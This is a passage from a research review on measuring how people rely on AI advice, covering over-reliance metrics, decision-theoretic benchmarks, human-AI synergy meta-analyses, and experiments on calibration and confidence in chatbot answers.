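Evidence from clinicians shows how much the first answer can matter. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed four studies in which clinicians read knee scans, heart traces, spinal X-rays or endoscopy videos, first alone and then with AI advice. It reports more than 15,000 decisions, most of them from the endoscopy study, by 330 clinicians, though the samples it describes add up to 314.

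The final diagnosis matched the AI's in 79% of cases. But only 7% of recommendations led a clinician to switch to the AI's diagnosis, so in the other 72% the clinician had already reached it. In the knee study, the final diagnosis matched the AI's in 71% of cases, and only 3% of recommendations led to a switch. When those radiologists were wrong and the AI was right, they kept their own diagnosis several times as often as they switched to the AI's.

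Campagner and colleagues object that RAIR and RSR use only a small part of the data. Dan's RSR comes from 12 of his 100 cases. They propose odds ratios based on all the recommendations. For over-reliance, they compare the odds that a person abandons a right answer after wrong advice with the odds that the person keeps it. For Dan, this is (3/97) / (9/91), or 0.31. They argue that the larger denominators make the estimate more certain, but this seems mistaken. The other 88 cases don't show whether Dan abandons right answers when the AI is wrong. Dividing 3 by 9, which uses only the 12 relevant cases, gives almost the same result, 0.33. Researchers need more cases like these 12 to get a more certain estimate.

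They also try to use the cases that Schemmer and colleagues drop. They count a case where the clinician and the AI are both right as appropriate reliance only if the clinician's confidence rises, and a case where both are wrong only if it falls. This is reasonable because advice can affect people without changing their answers, but a radiologist who is already certain of a correct diagnosis can't become more certain, so the case lowers her score. This may partly explain why the appropriate reliance score in the knee study was only 0.28 out of 1, although the radiologists were right on 79% of scans before they saw any advice.

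### Whether the question changes the behaviour

Asking people to answer before they see an AI's advice probably makes them rely on it less, as experiments by Fogliato and colleagues and by Yan suggest. Bo and colleagues could not test this, because everyone in their trial answered first. They chose this design partly because they thought paid online participants would otherwise not engage with the questions, which could inflate measured over-reliance. They also accept that answering first itself prompts people to think, and that many chatbot users will skip that step. So even the baseline group got some help, and the interventions might have had larger or smaller effects on people who saw the advice immediately.

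The payment scheme may have had the opposite effect. Participants could earn one bonus for a correct first answer and another for a correct second answer. Someone torn between two options could choose a different one each time to improve their chance of earning at least one bonus, and the switch would look as if the chatbot had persuaded them.

To deal with the problem, the experimenter could randomly assign some participants to see the advice straight away. Their RAIR and RSR would be unknown, but their accuracy and traditional over-reliance could be compared with those of the participants who answered first. The difference would show how much answering first had changed the final answers.

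### Who takes part, and in what

Most of the evidence on these measures comes from people with no special knowledge of the task. Raees and Papangelis selected 22 studies from 729 search results, and 20 of the 22 used lay participants, mostly online workers. In about 45% of the studies, the task was unrelated to the participants' expertise. The studies had an average of 309 participants, and seven used a simulated AI.

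Experts may behave differently, as the knee radiologists did, and their counts are also harder to interpret. RAIR includes only cases that a person first got wrong, and for a good radiologist these are few and probably difficult. A low RAIR could then mean that she is stubborn, or that the cases were too hard for her to tell whether the AI was right. This is a problem when comparing experts with novices, but much less of a problem when comparing interventions in a randomized experiment, because the groups should make similar first mistakes.

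The counts also work only if the advice is a single answer that a person either accepts or rejects. Bo and colleagues met this condition by showing fixed text and allowing no follow-up questions. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that in an ordinary conversation with a chatbot, a person may accept its argument but reject its recommendation, or be influenced by an early suggestion that shapes the rest of the exchange. For writing or programming, they suggest measuring how much of the chatbot's text remains in the final version. That would measure reliance without requiring a first answer or a correct one, but it could not show whether the person was right to keep the text.

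## Comparing people with an ideal decision-maker: a 2024 proposal

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) propose comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who makes the best possible use of only the information available at the time. They object to the traditional count of over-reliance because it depends on the correct answer, which the person couldn't see when deciding. For example, if an AI is usually right about sharp photographs, following it on a sharp photograph is sensible even if the AI is wrong about that one, but the traditional count would still include the decision as over-reliance.

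The same reasoning applies to deciding whether to carry an umbrella. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a person loses 50 points for carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 100 for going without one in the rain. If the chance of rain is p, the average loss is 50(1 − p) with the umbrella and 100p without it, so carrying it is better whenever p is above one third. When the chance of rain is 40%, a sensible person takes the umbrella, although most such days stay dry.

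Guo and colleagues also think the usual definition leads to contradictions. When people with an AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, they would have done better by following it more, which suggests under-reliance. Yet researchers who examined such results found that most of the lost performance came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests over-reliance. The usual definition also treats a near toss-up the same as an obvious mistake.

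### Four scores and two losses

In the framework, a person has their own answer, sees the AI's answer, and chooses between the two. Let h be the person's own answer, m the AI's answer, d the final decision and y the correct answer. The payoff function S(d, y) gives the points for deciding d when the correct answer is y. The available information, v, consists of the case and both answers. The reliance rate, γ, is the share of disagreements in which the person chooses the AI's answer.

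Guo and colleagues define four scores, where E is an average over cases and "| v" means "given the information v":

- The rational baseline is the score of the person alone or the AI alone, whichever is higher: R₀ = max{E[S(h, y)], E[S(m, y)]}.
- The rational benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker who picks the answer with the higher expected payoff in each case: R = E[max{E[S(h, y) | v], E[S(m, y) | v]}].
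- The benchmark at the person's own reliance rate, R(γ), is the best score possible for someone who follows the AI in exactly a share γ of the disagreements. The ideal decision-maker ranks the disagreements by how much better the AI's answer is likely to be, and follows the AI from the top of the list until the quota runs out.
- The person's actual score is B = E[S(d, y)].

The gap between the ideal and the person then splits in two:

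R − B = [R − R(γ)] + [R(γ) − B]

The first part is the reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. It can't be negative, because the ideal decision-maker can't do better with a quota than without one. The second part is the discrimination loss, which comes from following the AI in the wrong cases. It can't be negative either, provided the person always picks one of the two answers and knows nothing that the ideal decision-maker doesn't. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by R − R₀, the most anyone could gain by combining the two sets of answers.

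Dan scores one point for each right answer on 100 photographs. His own answer and the AI's are both right on 50 photographs. They disagree on 42, where the AI is right 30 times and Dan 12 times. Dan follows the AI on 21 of the 42 and scores 77. Someone who always knew which answer was right would score 50 + 42 = 92. If that person could follow the AI only 21 times, they would do so only where it is right and keep Dan's answer on the other 21, scoring 50 + 21 + 12 = 83. Dan therefore loses 9 points (92 − 83) by following the AI too rarely and 6 (83 − 77) by following it in the wrong cases.

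These figures assume perfect knowledge, but the framework's benchmark is supposed to use only the available information. Suppose the only useful clue is whether a pair of photographs is sharp. Of the 42 disagreements, 28 are on sharp pairs, where the AI is right 24 times and Dan 4 times. The other 14 are on blurred pairs, where the AI is right 6 times and Dan 8 times. The ideal decision-maker follows the AI on every sharp pair and keeps Dan's answer on every blurred one, scoring 50 + 24 + 8 = 82.

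| | Perfect knowledge | Sharpness only |
|---|---|---|
| Rational baseline, R₀ | 80 | 80 |
| Rational benchmark, R | 92 | 82 |
| Benchmark at Dan's rate, R(γ) | 83 | 77 |
| Dan's score, B | 77 | 77 |
| Reliance loss, R − R(γ) | 9 | 5 |
| Discrimination loss, R(γ) − B | 6 | 0 |

Dan now has no discrimination loss. Nobody who followed the AI 21 times and knew only whether the photographs were sharp could have chosen better, and his only fault was following it too rarely. The ideal decision-maker accepts four of the AI's mistakes on sharp pairs and keeps only 8 of Dan's 12 right answers, which gives an RSR of 0.67, worse than Dan's 0.75.

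The two losses can also move in opposite directions. When the designers added a warning, Dan followed the AI only 13 times and scored 73. Someone with perfect knowledge who followed it that often could score at most 75. Dan's discrimination loss therefore fell from 6 points to 2, but his reliance loss rose from 9 to 17. Guo and colleagues accept that changing one loss will usually change the other.

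However, a person can have a low discrimination loss without good judgment. Someone who always follows the AI, or always ignores it, has a discrimination loss of exactly zero, because there is only one way to follow all of the advice or none of it. Researchers therefore need to report the reliance rate alongside the losses.

### Estimating what an ideal decision-maker could know

In a real experiment, researchers don't start with a list of useful clues. If the cases are hotel reviews or exam questions, each one is different, so researchers have to decide which cases are alike before they can use the data to estimate how often the AI is right about similar cases.

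Guo and colleagues deal with this by calculating two versions of the benchmark. For the upper version, they assume that the experiment's records describe the cases completely. An ideal decision-maker who recognises a particular question then knows its answer, which is close to perfect knowledge. For the lower version, they group similar cases into clusters and let the ideal decision-maker see only which cluster a case belongs to, much as sharpness divided the photographs into two groups. Using more clusters gives a higher but less reliable score, so the researchers choose the number of clusters by testing the results on data they held back.

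Their main results use the upper version, which reintroduces much of the hindsight they object to. They reached the same conclusions when they repeated the analyses with the lower version, so the choice of version does not seem to affect the direction of the findings. It may affect the size of the losses, as it did for Dan.

### Three earlier experiments, re-analysed

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three published experiments. In the first, by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan in 2019, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Lai and Tan had reported that people did better and accepted more advice when the AI gave them more information. Guo and colleagues found that the AI alone did better than people using the AI in every condition, and that even an ideal decision-maker could hardly improve on the AI by consulting the human answers. The experiment was therefore poorly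 suited to finding a benefit from combining the two, which a researcher could have discovered before testing any explanations.

Participants who were told the AI's accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss than those who saw a heatmap of important words, but the two groups had a similar reliance loss. Guo and colleagues suggest that knowing the accuracy helped people tell when the AI was more likely to be right than they were. This is puzzling because the accuracy figure was the same for every review. Participants who were told the accuracy also accepted the most advice. The largest possible discrimination loss shrinks as people get closer to accepting all advice, which might explain part of the difference.

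The second experiment, by Gagan Bansal and colleagues in 2021, used LSAT questions, like Bo and colleagues' trial. People with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations didn't help, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations caused over-reliance. In the re-analysis, participants did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of their shortfall from the ideal came from following the AI on the wrong questions. If this is right, designers should put less effort into adjusting people's overall trust and more into helping them notice which answers are doubtful.

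Participants in that experiment saw the AI's answer immediately, so Guo and colleagues had no first answers to use and had to model the human answers to each question. The 2024 conference paper explicitly assumed that people make their own prediction first, but a later version requires only that they could make one.

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) reanalyzed the same data using a different method. On the LSAT questions, people alone were right 58.2% of the time, the AI alone 65.0%, and people with the AI 69.3%. A team that took the AI's answer whenever it was right, and otherwise answered like an unaided person, would have scored 85.5%. People with the AI therefore gained 4.3 points over the AI alone, or 21% of the possible 20.5. Like Dan's score of 92, this ceiling assumes perfect knowledge of when the AI is right, so people probably achieved more than 21% of the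 realistically achievable gain.

In the third experiment, by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues in 2021, participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's assessment immediately, and others made their own prediction first. The original analysis showed no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. Guo and colleagues found that people who predicted first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. Predicting first seems to have brought their overall rate of reliance closer to the ideal without helping them recognize when to rely on the AI.

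### Beating the better of the two

Many researchers use the accuracy of the person and the AI together as their outcome. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, call an improvement over the person alone "augmentation" and an improvement over both the person alone and the AI alone "synergy". Dan scores 62 alone and 77 with the AI, which scores 80 alone, so his result is augmentation but not synergy. Other researchers call synergy "complementary performance", which in Guo and colleagues' terms means that B is higher than R₀.

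Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences with Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). The losses were mainly in tasks where people chose between fixed options. For tasks such as writing, the combination had a small advantage that could have been due to chance.

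People working with an AI outperformed both the people alone and the AI alone when the people were better at the task than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust themselves. Their example is a set of experiments in which the AI was always 73% accurate. With its help, people's accuracy rose from 55% to 69% on hotel reviews and from 81% to 90% on photographs of birds. Only the bird result meets the test for synergy, which is to beat both the people alone and the AI alone. But accuracy rose by 14 points on the reviews and only 9 on the birds, so the test does not show which group benefited more from the advice.

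Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, therefore built a self-updating meta-analysis of generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. In the October 2026 version, covering 420 papers, people with an AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35, 95% interval −0.52 to −0.18). Removing outlying experiments shrank the second difference to −0.20. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI working alone, so most of the experimenters could not tell whether the person was adding anything. The combination did relatively better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the work, although that comparison was exploratory.

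Conversation with an AI may help people more than one-way advice does. Riedl and Weidmann also analysed data from 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in dialogue with one of two 2024 models, GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B. Working alone, people answered 55.5% of questions correctly, GPT-4o 71% and Llama-3.1-8B 39%. People working with either model did better than both people alone and that model alone. They improved even on questions that the model usually got wrong by itself. In Bansal and colleagues' data, by contrast, people with the AI did worse than people alone on all 23 questions that the AI got wrong across three tasks.

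Bansal's experiment showed synergy on its 20 LSAT questions, but it can't establish that the combination would do better than the AI on other LSAT questions. When Riedl and Weidmann treated the 20 questions as a sample from a larger pool, the combination's advantage of 4.2 points had an interval from −2.1 to 9.9. Recruiting more participants would not have reduced this uncertainty much.

Whether synergy should be the primary outcome depends on the decision being made. If a hospital is choosing between an AI alone and an AI with a doctor, it needs to know whether the doctor adds anything. If the law requires a doctor to decide, the comparison with the doctor alone is more useful. In both cases, an estimate of R would show how much improvement was possible. Passing the test by one point is impressive if the ideal decision-maker could gain only two points, as in the sharpness example, but less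 so if it could gain twelve.

An AI's accuracy doesn't determine that potential gain. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) makes this point in theory by treating the joint value of the human's and the AI's information as the quantity that matters for assistance. Guo and colleagues tested the idea in their 2025 paper by asking 421 people to estimate house prices with one of two equally accurate AIs. One AI used two features that the experimenters had made hard for people to interpret, so it had more to add to human judgment. It reduced people's errors by 6.2 percentage points, and the other AI reduced them by 6.0. The difference was in the predicted direction but very small. It was larger when an extra explanation highlighted where the AI had information that people lacked (6.9 against 5.3).

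### Payoffs and information the researcher can't see

To calculate any of these benchmarks, a researcher must assign a value to every outcome. Giving one point per right answer is convenient but treats all errors alike, and at a border, letting an impostor through may be much worse than delaying an honest traveller. Changing these values, which make up the payoff function, can change both the ideal reliance rate and the size of each loss. As a partial remedy, Guo and colleagues (2025) propose checking whether one AI is more informative than another under a family of payoff functions.

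The formula can't represent some values, such as Schemmer and colleagues' concern about doctors who abandon correct diagnoses. S depends only on the final answer and the truth, so a wrong answer gets the same score whether the AI talked Dan into it or he reached it alone. The framework also allows only two choices, the person's answer or the AI's. It doesn't cover numerical estimates that fall between them, or conversations that produce an answer neither would have reached alone. In such a conversation, people could score higher than the framework's ideal decision-maker.

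They could also do so by knowing something the researcher didn't record. The information v includes Dan's first answer but not how sure he was of it. If he keeps an answer because he recognises the face, he is using a clue that the ideal decision-maker lacks. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) describes a way to measure how much useful information people's decisions contain beyond the recorded clues. This can show that something is missing from the recorded clues, but not what.

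More often, participants know less than the ideal decision-maker. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers can't blame participants for poor decisions unless they gave participants enough information to work out the best one, including the payoffs and some way to learn how likely each outcome is. They examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions. In 39, the researchers concluded that people's decisions were flawed, but only 10 of those 39 met this standard in even one condition. In the other 29, participants may have seemed to show bad judgment partly because they were guessing at rules that nobody had explained.

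Even participants who know the rules may have other aims. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) warns that payment can become their main motive, rather than the imagined stakes of the decision. Hullman and colleagues recommend paying people by the same rule that the researcher uses to judge them, but this doesn't account for effort. Guo and colleagues describe a hypothetical experiment in which a right answer earns 50 cents. Suppose that checking the AI's advice would make a participant ten percentage points more likely to be right. Checking is then worth five cents. If it takes two minutes, she may reasonably accept the advice without checking, and the researcher will record a loss.

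## Confidence checked against correct answers: the calibration gap study

Guo and colleagues' ideal decision-maker knows how likely the AI is to be right in each case, but real users have to guess, and with a chatbot they mostly rely on how it words its answer. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how good these guesses are. Participants read a language model's answers to exam and trivia questions and stated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these probabilities with the correct answers and with the model's own internal estimates. Participants tended to overestimate the answers' accuracy, and their probabilities were much worse than the model's estimates at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the final version, which UC Irvine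 (2025) announced that January.

"Confidence" here means confidence in the AI's answer, whereas in most of the experiments described so far it meant people's confidence in their own final answer. The same formulas work for both, but a user who has solved a problem herself can be sure of her answer whatever she thinks of the AI.

### Reading a model's confidence and asking for a person's

The researchers used three models: GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini from OpenAI, and PaLM2 from Google. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. GPT-4o mini gave short answers to questions from a trivia collection.

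A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers took the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and rescaled them to add up to 100%. They used the resulting probability of the chosen letter as the model's confidence. For the trivia questions, they asked the model whether the answer it had given was true or false, and used the probability of "true" as its confidence.

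They then had the model explain its answer. Participants saw the question and the explanation, but not the model's probability, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. On the multiple-choice questions, they also gave their own answer. The researchers left out this step for trivia because people might have looked up the answers.

The 301 participants were Americans recruited through Prolific, and each rated 40 answers. Of the participants, 122 saw the models' ordinary explanations, and 179 saw explanations that the researchers had altered in length and wording.

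The researchers picked 350 exam questions for each model and 336 trivia questions so that the model's confidence would range fairly evenly from low to high. As a result, participants saw many more doubtful answers than a user normally would. GPT-4o mini was right on 63% of the selected trivia questions, compared with 85% of the 5,000 they were drawn from. Someone who expected it to be right 80% of the time would have greatly overestimated its accuracy in the experiment but slightly underestimated it on the full set.

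### Four ways to score confidence

Suppose Emma and Frank each answer 100 questions, say how sure they are of each answer, and get 80 right. Emma says she is 80% sure every time. Frank says he is 90% sure of 50 answers, all of which are right, and 50% sure of the other 50, of which 30 are right.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual measure of calibration. Researchers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence. In each bin, they take the difference between the average confidence and the share of right answers, ignoring its sign. They then average these differences, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

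ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin / all answers) × |average confidence − share right|

Emma has one bin and no error. Frank's error is 0.5 × |0.9 − 1.0| + 0.5 × |0.5 − 0.6| = 0.10.

Signed overconfidence is average confidence minus the share of correct answers. Emma's is 0. Frank's is 0.70 − 0.80 = −0.10, so he is underconfident. Steyvers and colleagues report a related measure that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy.

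AUC ("area under the curve") measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. With 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, there are 1,600 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Emma's pairs are all ties, so her AUC is 0.5. Frank gives the right answer higher confidence in 50 × 20 = 1,000 pairs and both answers equal confidence in 30 × 20 = 600, so his AUC is (1,000 + 300) / 1,600 = 0.81.

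The Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Emma's score is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. Frank's is 0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.5² = 0.13.

| | Emma | Frank |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 80 | 80 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.10 |
| Signed overconfidence | 0 | −0.10 |
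| AUC | 0.5 | 0.81 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.13 |

Emma is perfectly calibrated, but Frank is better at judging individual answers. If each could check 50 answers, Frank would check the ones he had marked 50% and find all 20 of his mistakes. Emma would have to choose at random and could expect to find 10 mistakes.

The Brier score reflects both qualities. Both people would score 0.16 if they stated their overall accuracy every time. Frank's score improves by 0.04 because he separates his safer answers from his riskier ones, and worsens by 0.01 because he misstates how safe each group is.

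### The two gaps

The calibration gap is the difference between people's calibration error and the model's. The discrimination gap is the difference between their AUCs. The "matched wording" rows below come from an analysis of the altered explanations.

| | GPT-3.5, exam questions | PaLM2, exam questions | GPT-4o mini, trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error: model | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
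| Calibration error: people, ordinary explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| Calibration error: people, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| AUC: model | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| AUC: people, ordinary explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| AUC: people, matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

On the exam questions, people's calibration error was at least about twice the model's, and most of it was overconfidence. On trivia, the calibration gap almost vanished (0.024). A researcher who used only trivia, with calibration as the primary outcome, would have concluded that people's confidence reflected the model's reliability nearly as well as the model's own confidence did. But the discrimination gap on trivia was the largest of the three, at 0.188. With all three models, people were only a little better than chance at giving more confidence to right answers than to wrong ones.

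People who thought they knew a subject were no better at judging whether the answers were correct. For GPT-3.5, participants who rated their own expertise above 50% had an AUC of 0.600, compared with 0.579 for the rest, and their calibration error was almost the same.

These models are old, and current ones would answer far more of the questions correctly. But separating right answers from wrong ones is still hard, even with access to a model's internal signals. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published results on factual questions and finds that AUCs for models' confidence cluster between 0.70 and 0.85, about the same as in Steyvers and colleagues' study. In one example, cutting a model's error rate from 25% to 5% requires discarding more than half of its correct answers. The paper also cites evidence that calibration and discrimination are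 only weakly correlated across methods of measuring a model's confidence, so Emma's combination of good calibration and no discrimination also occurs in models.

### Longer answers and less certain wording

In the second set of experiments, the researchers told the models to say that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", whatever their real confidence. They also varied the length of the responses. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. A third version gave only the answer and the expression of certainty, in about nine words.

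Participants' confidence rose with each step in wording from "not sure" to "sure". They were also more confident when explanations were longer, although longer explanations did not help them spot mistakes. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the nine-word version. The data were about four times as probable if length did not affect discrimination as if it did, which is moderate evidence of no effect.

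Steyvers and colleagues then asked what would happen if a model's wording matched its confidence. To find out, they took the ratings they had already collected and kept only those where the wording happened to match. For GPT-3.5, that meant "not sure" when the model's confidence was 65% or less, "somewhat sure" up to 75%, and "sure" above that. Both gaps were smaller in the remaining ratings for all three models. On trivia, people's calibration error was lower than the model's.

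This improvement is probably overestimated, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the results for GPT-3.5 were an AUC of 0.649 and a calibration error of 0.203, which are still better than with ordinary explanations. As with Bo and colleagues' reminder, people might also stop noticing the warnings after weeks of use.

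The more accurate ratings did not lead to better answers. Participants gave the same answer as the model on 82% of the multiple-choice questions. When they gave a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Matching the wording to the model's confidence did not change this, because a participant who rightly doubted an answer about physics usually had no better one. In Guo and colleagues' terms, an ideal decision-maker could have gained very little by combining the participants' answers with the model's.

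Users outside the experiment could look up the answer or ask a colleague, so knowing when to doubt the AI would help them more. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports an experiment in which people made better decisions when the AI's stated confidence better distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones.

### Calibration as the primary outcome

The main argument for measuring calibration is that it doesn't improve just because people become more confident. Long explanations raised participants' confidence in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, and a company that measured only confidence could present this as a success. Under a calibration measure, the same change would count as a harm if people were already overconfident in the answers.

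Measuring calibration requires knowing the correct answers. These are easy to get for exam questions, but they may take years to get for a medical prognosis and may never exist for a hiring decision.

It also takes many answers per person. Suppose someone is perfectly calibrated and says 80% on ten answers. By luck alone, the share she gets right will differ from 80% by about ten percentage points on average, so she will seem as badly calibrated as Frank. Steyvers and colleagues found 40 ratings per participant too few, so they pooled everyone's ratings to calculate calibration error. But pooling can hide individual miscalibration. If one person says 80% and is right every time, and another says 80% and is right 60% of the time, together they look perfectly calibrated.

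The choice of bins also affects the calibration error. Suppose Grace reports 90% confidence in 50 answers and gets 35 right, then reports 70% confidence in another 50 and gets 45 right. With separate bins for 70% and 90%, her calibration error is 0.20. With one bin above 50%, her average confidence and her accuracy are both 80%, so her error is 0, although she is wrong more often when she feels surer. An experimenter who hasn't fixed the bins in advance can choose between these results. Steyvers and colleagues acknowledge that binning can make the error look too small, but argue that this matters little when comparing conditions.

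The most serious objection is that a person can score perfectly by reporting the AI's overall accuracy as their confidence in every answer, as Emma does. If calibration error is the primary outcome, a designer can meet the target by telling users that the AI is right 80% of the time and encouraging them to do the same.

AUC would reveal this, but it also requires an answer key and plenty of mistakes. If someone rates 20 right answers and 20 wrong ones at random, the standard error of the AUC is about 0.09, so a single participant's score of 0.59 could easily be chance. An average over 40 participants is much more reliable. In experiments where each person sees only three wrong answers, individual scores are almost useless. AUC also doesn't measure the level of confidence. If Frank said 30% and 10% instead of 90% and 50%, his AUC would still be 0.81, though he would be far too unsure of himself.

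The Brier score avoids both problems and doesn't require bins. People get their best expected score by stating what they believe, so an experimenter can pay participants based on it. However, it depends heavily on how many answers are right. Someone who gets 95 of 100 right and always says 95% has a Brier score of 0.05, much better than Frank's, even though they can't tell any right answer from a wrong one. This matters in experiments with AI advice because the advice changes how many answers people get right. If an intervention improves the Brier score, researchers still have to report accuracy and AUC separately to explain why.

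### Confidence ratings without an answer key

Asking people how confident they feel takes seconds and works in any task, including those with no agreed answer. It may also help predict what they will do next. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) cites experiments in which people asked for advice less often when they were confident in their own ability, and more often when they were confident in the advice. *Knowing (Not) to Know* likewise treats experts' confidence in their own ability as a guide to whether they will hand a prediction to an AI. A doctor who feels certain may not order another test, whether or not she is right, so a researcher who wants to predict that choice could reasonably start by measuring the doctor's confidence.

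Whether a change in confidence is good or bad depends on how often people are right. An AI that raises people's average confidence from 60% to 75% helps them if they are right 75% of the time and harms them if they are right half the time. Researchers need the correct answers to tell which is the case, and they can use the same answers to calculate calibration.

People's confidence may also not match their performance. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes a study of about 500 people in which those who used ChatGPT on law-school logic questions did better but overestimated how well they had done. PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* reports that participants' confidence was high whether they were right or wrong, and that paying them did not correct the overestimation.

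Asking participants how confident they are may change the behaviour under study. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) suspect that it encouraged some participants to guess.

### More confident with a faulty AI

A widely discussed experiment shows how important it is to combine confidence with accuracy correctly. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer that comes to mind quickly. Some participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, chosen at random, with a short justification each time.

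In the first of three pre-registered studies, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult the chatbot. People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% right when it was faulty, counting the puzzles on which they didn't consult it. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles, and when they did, they gave its answer 93% of the time if it was right and 80% of the time if it was wrong. Their confidence averaged 77%, compared with 65% for people working alone.

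Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's answer with little scrutiny and stop reasoning for themselves. The 80% figure is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because participants did not give their own answer before seeing the AI's, and many of those who "surrendered" might have made the same tempting mistake alone. The large fall in accuracy, from 45.8% to 31.5%, is a better measure of the harm.

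In this first study, each participant gave a single confidence rating for all seven puzzles, including those the chatbot got right, so the rating should be compared with accuracy across all seven. The faulty chatbot was wrong about half the time, and people who used it got roughly 51% right overall, slightly more than people working alone. They were also much more confident. If we read the ratings as percentages, signed overconfidence rose from about 20 points to about 26.

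The increase in overconfidence depends on how often the researchers made the chatbot fail. If confidence had stayed at 77% but the chatbot had been wrong on fewer than about a third of the puzzles, overconfidence would have fallen, and the chatbot would have seemed to improve calibration.

Stronger evidence is that participants' confidence hardly changed with the number of faulty answers. Each additional puzzle with a faulty answer lowered their accuracy by nearly 6 percentage points on average, because the chance of success on one puzzle in seven fell from 71% to 31.5%. Their confidence fell by only 1.1 points per faulty answer (95% interval from a fall of 2.9 to a rise of 0.6). This fall was not statistically significant, and the interval rules out a fall close to what well-calibrated people would have shown.

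The third study, with 450 people, asked for confidence after every puzzle, which makes it much more informative.

| | Without the chatbot | Accurate chatbot | Faulty chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 53% | 74% | 38% |
| Average confidence | 78% | about 82% | about 82% |
| Signed overconfidence | 25 points | about 8 points | about 44 points |

Average confidence was 82% on puzzles where the chatbot was available, and it did not differ significantly between accurate and faulty chatbot answers. Across the two chatbot columns, people were right about 56% of the time, so they were overconfident by about 26 points, almost the same as without the chatbot. A study with overall overconfidence as its primary outcome would have found that access to the chatbot made practically no difference. It would have missed the harm, which was that people felt equally sure whether the chatbot had helped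 or misled them. Their confidence ratings were still somewhat informative, since an answer with 10 points more confidence had 22% higher odds of being right.

Raw confidence would have been an even worse way to judge the remedy Shaw and Nave tested. They paid some participants for each right answer and told them after each puzzle whether they were right. These participants rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% in the control group, and their accuracy on puzzles with the chatbot rose from 50% to 63%. Their confidence did not change significantly, so a researcher who measured only confidence would have missed this large improvement. A calibration measure would have recorded it because accuracy rose relative to confidence.

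A three-item trust questionnaire helped predict who would follow wrong advice. In the first study, the odds of following it were about 3.5 times higher for each standard deviation increase in trust. This links trust ratings to over-reliance more directly than the preferences between advisers in Musso and Kappes's experiments do, but it is a correlation, so lowering people's trust might not protect them.

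### Less confident after a disagreement

A different experiment found that AI advice lowered confidence. Salvador (2026), in *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions*, describes a study of 440 people by Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld of Ivey Business School, published in *Decision Support Systems* in August 2026. Participants talked briefly with another player, decided how much money to give them, and predicted how much that player had given in return. They rated their confidence and then saw what they believed was an AI's estimate, which the researchers had actually set above or below each participant's own prediction. Participants then made a final prediction and rated their confidence again.

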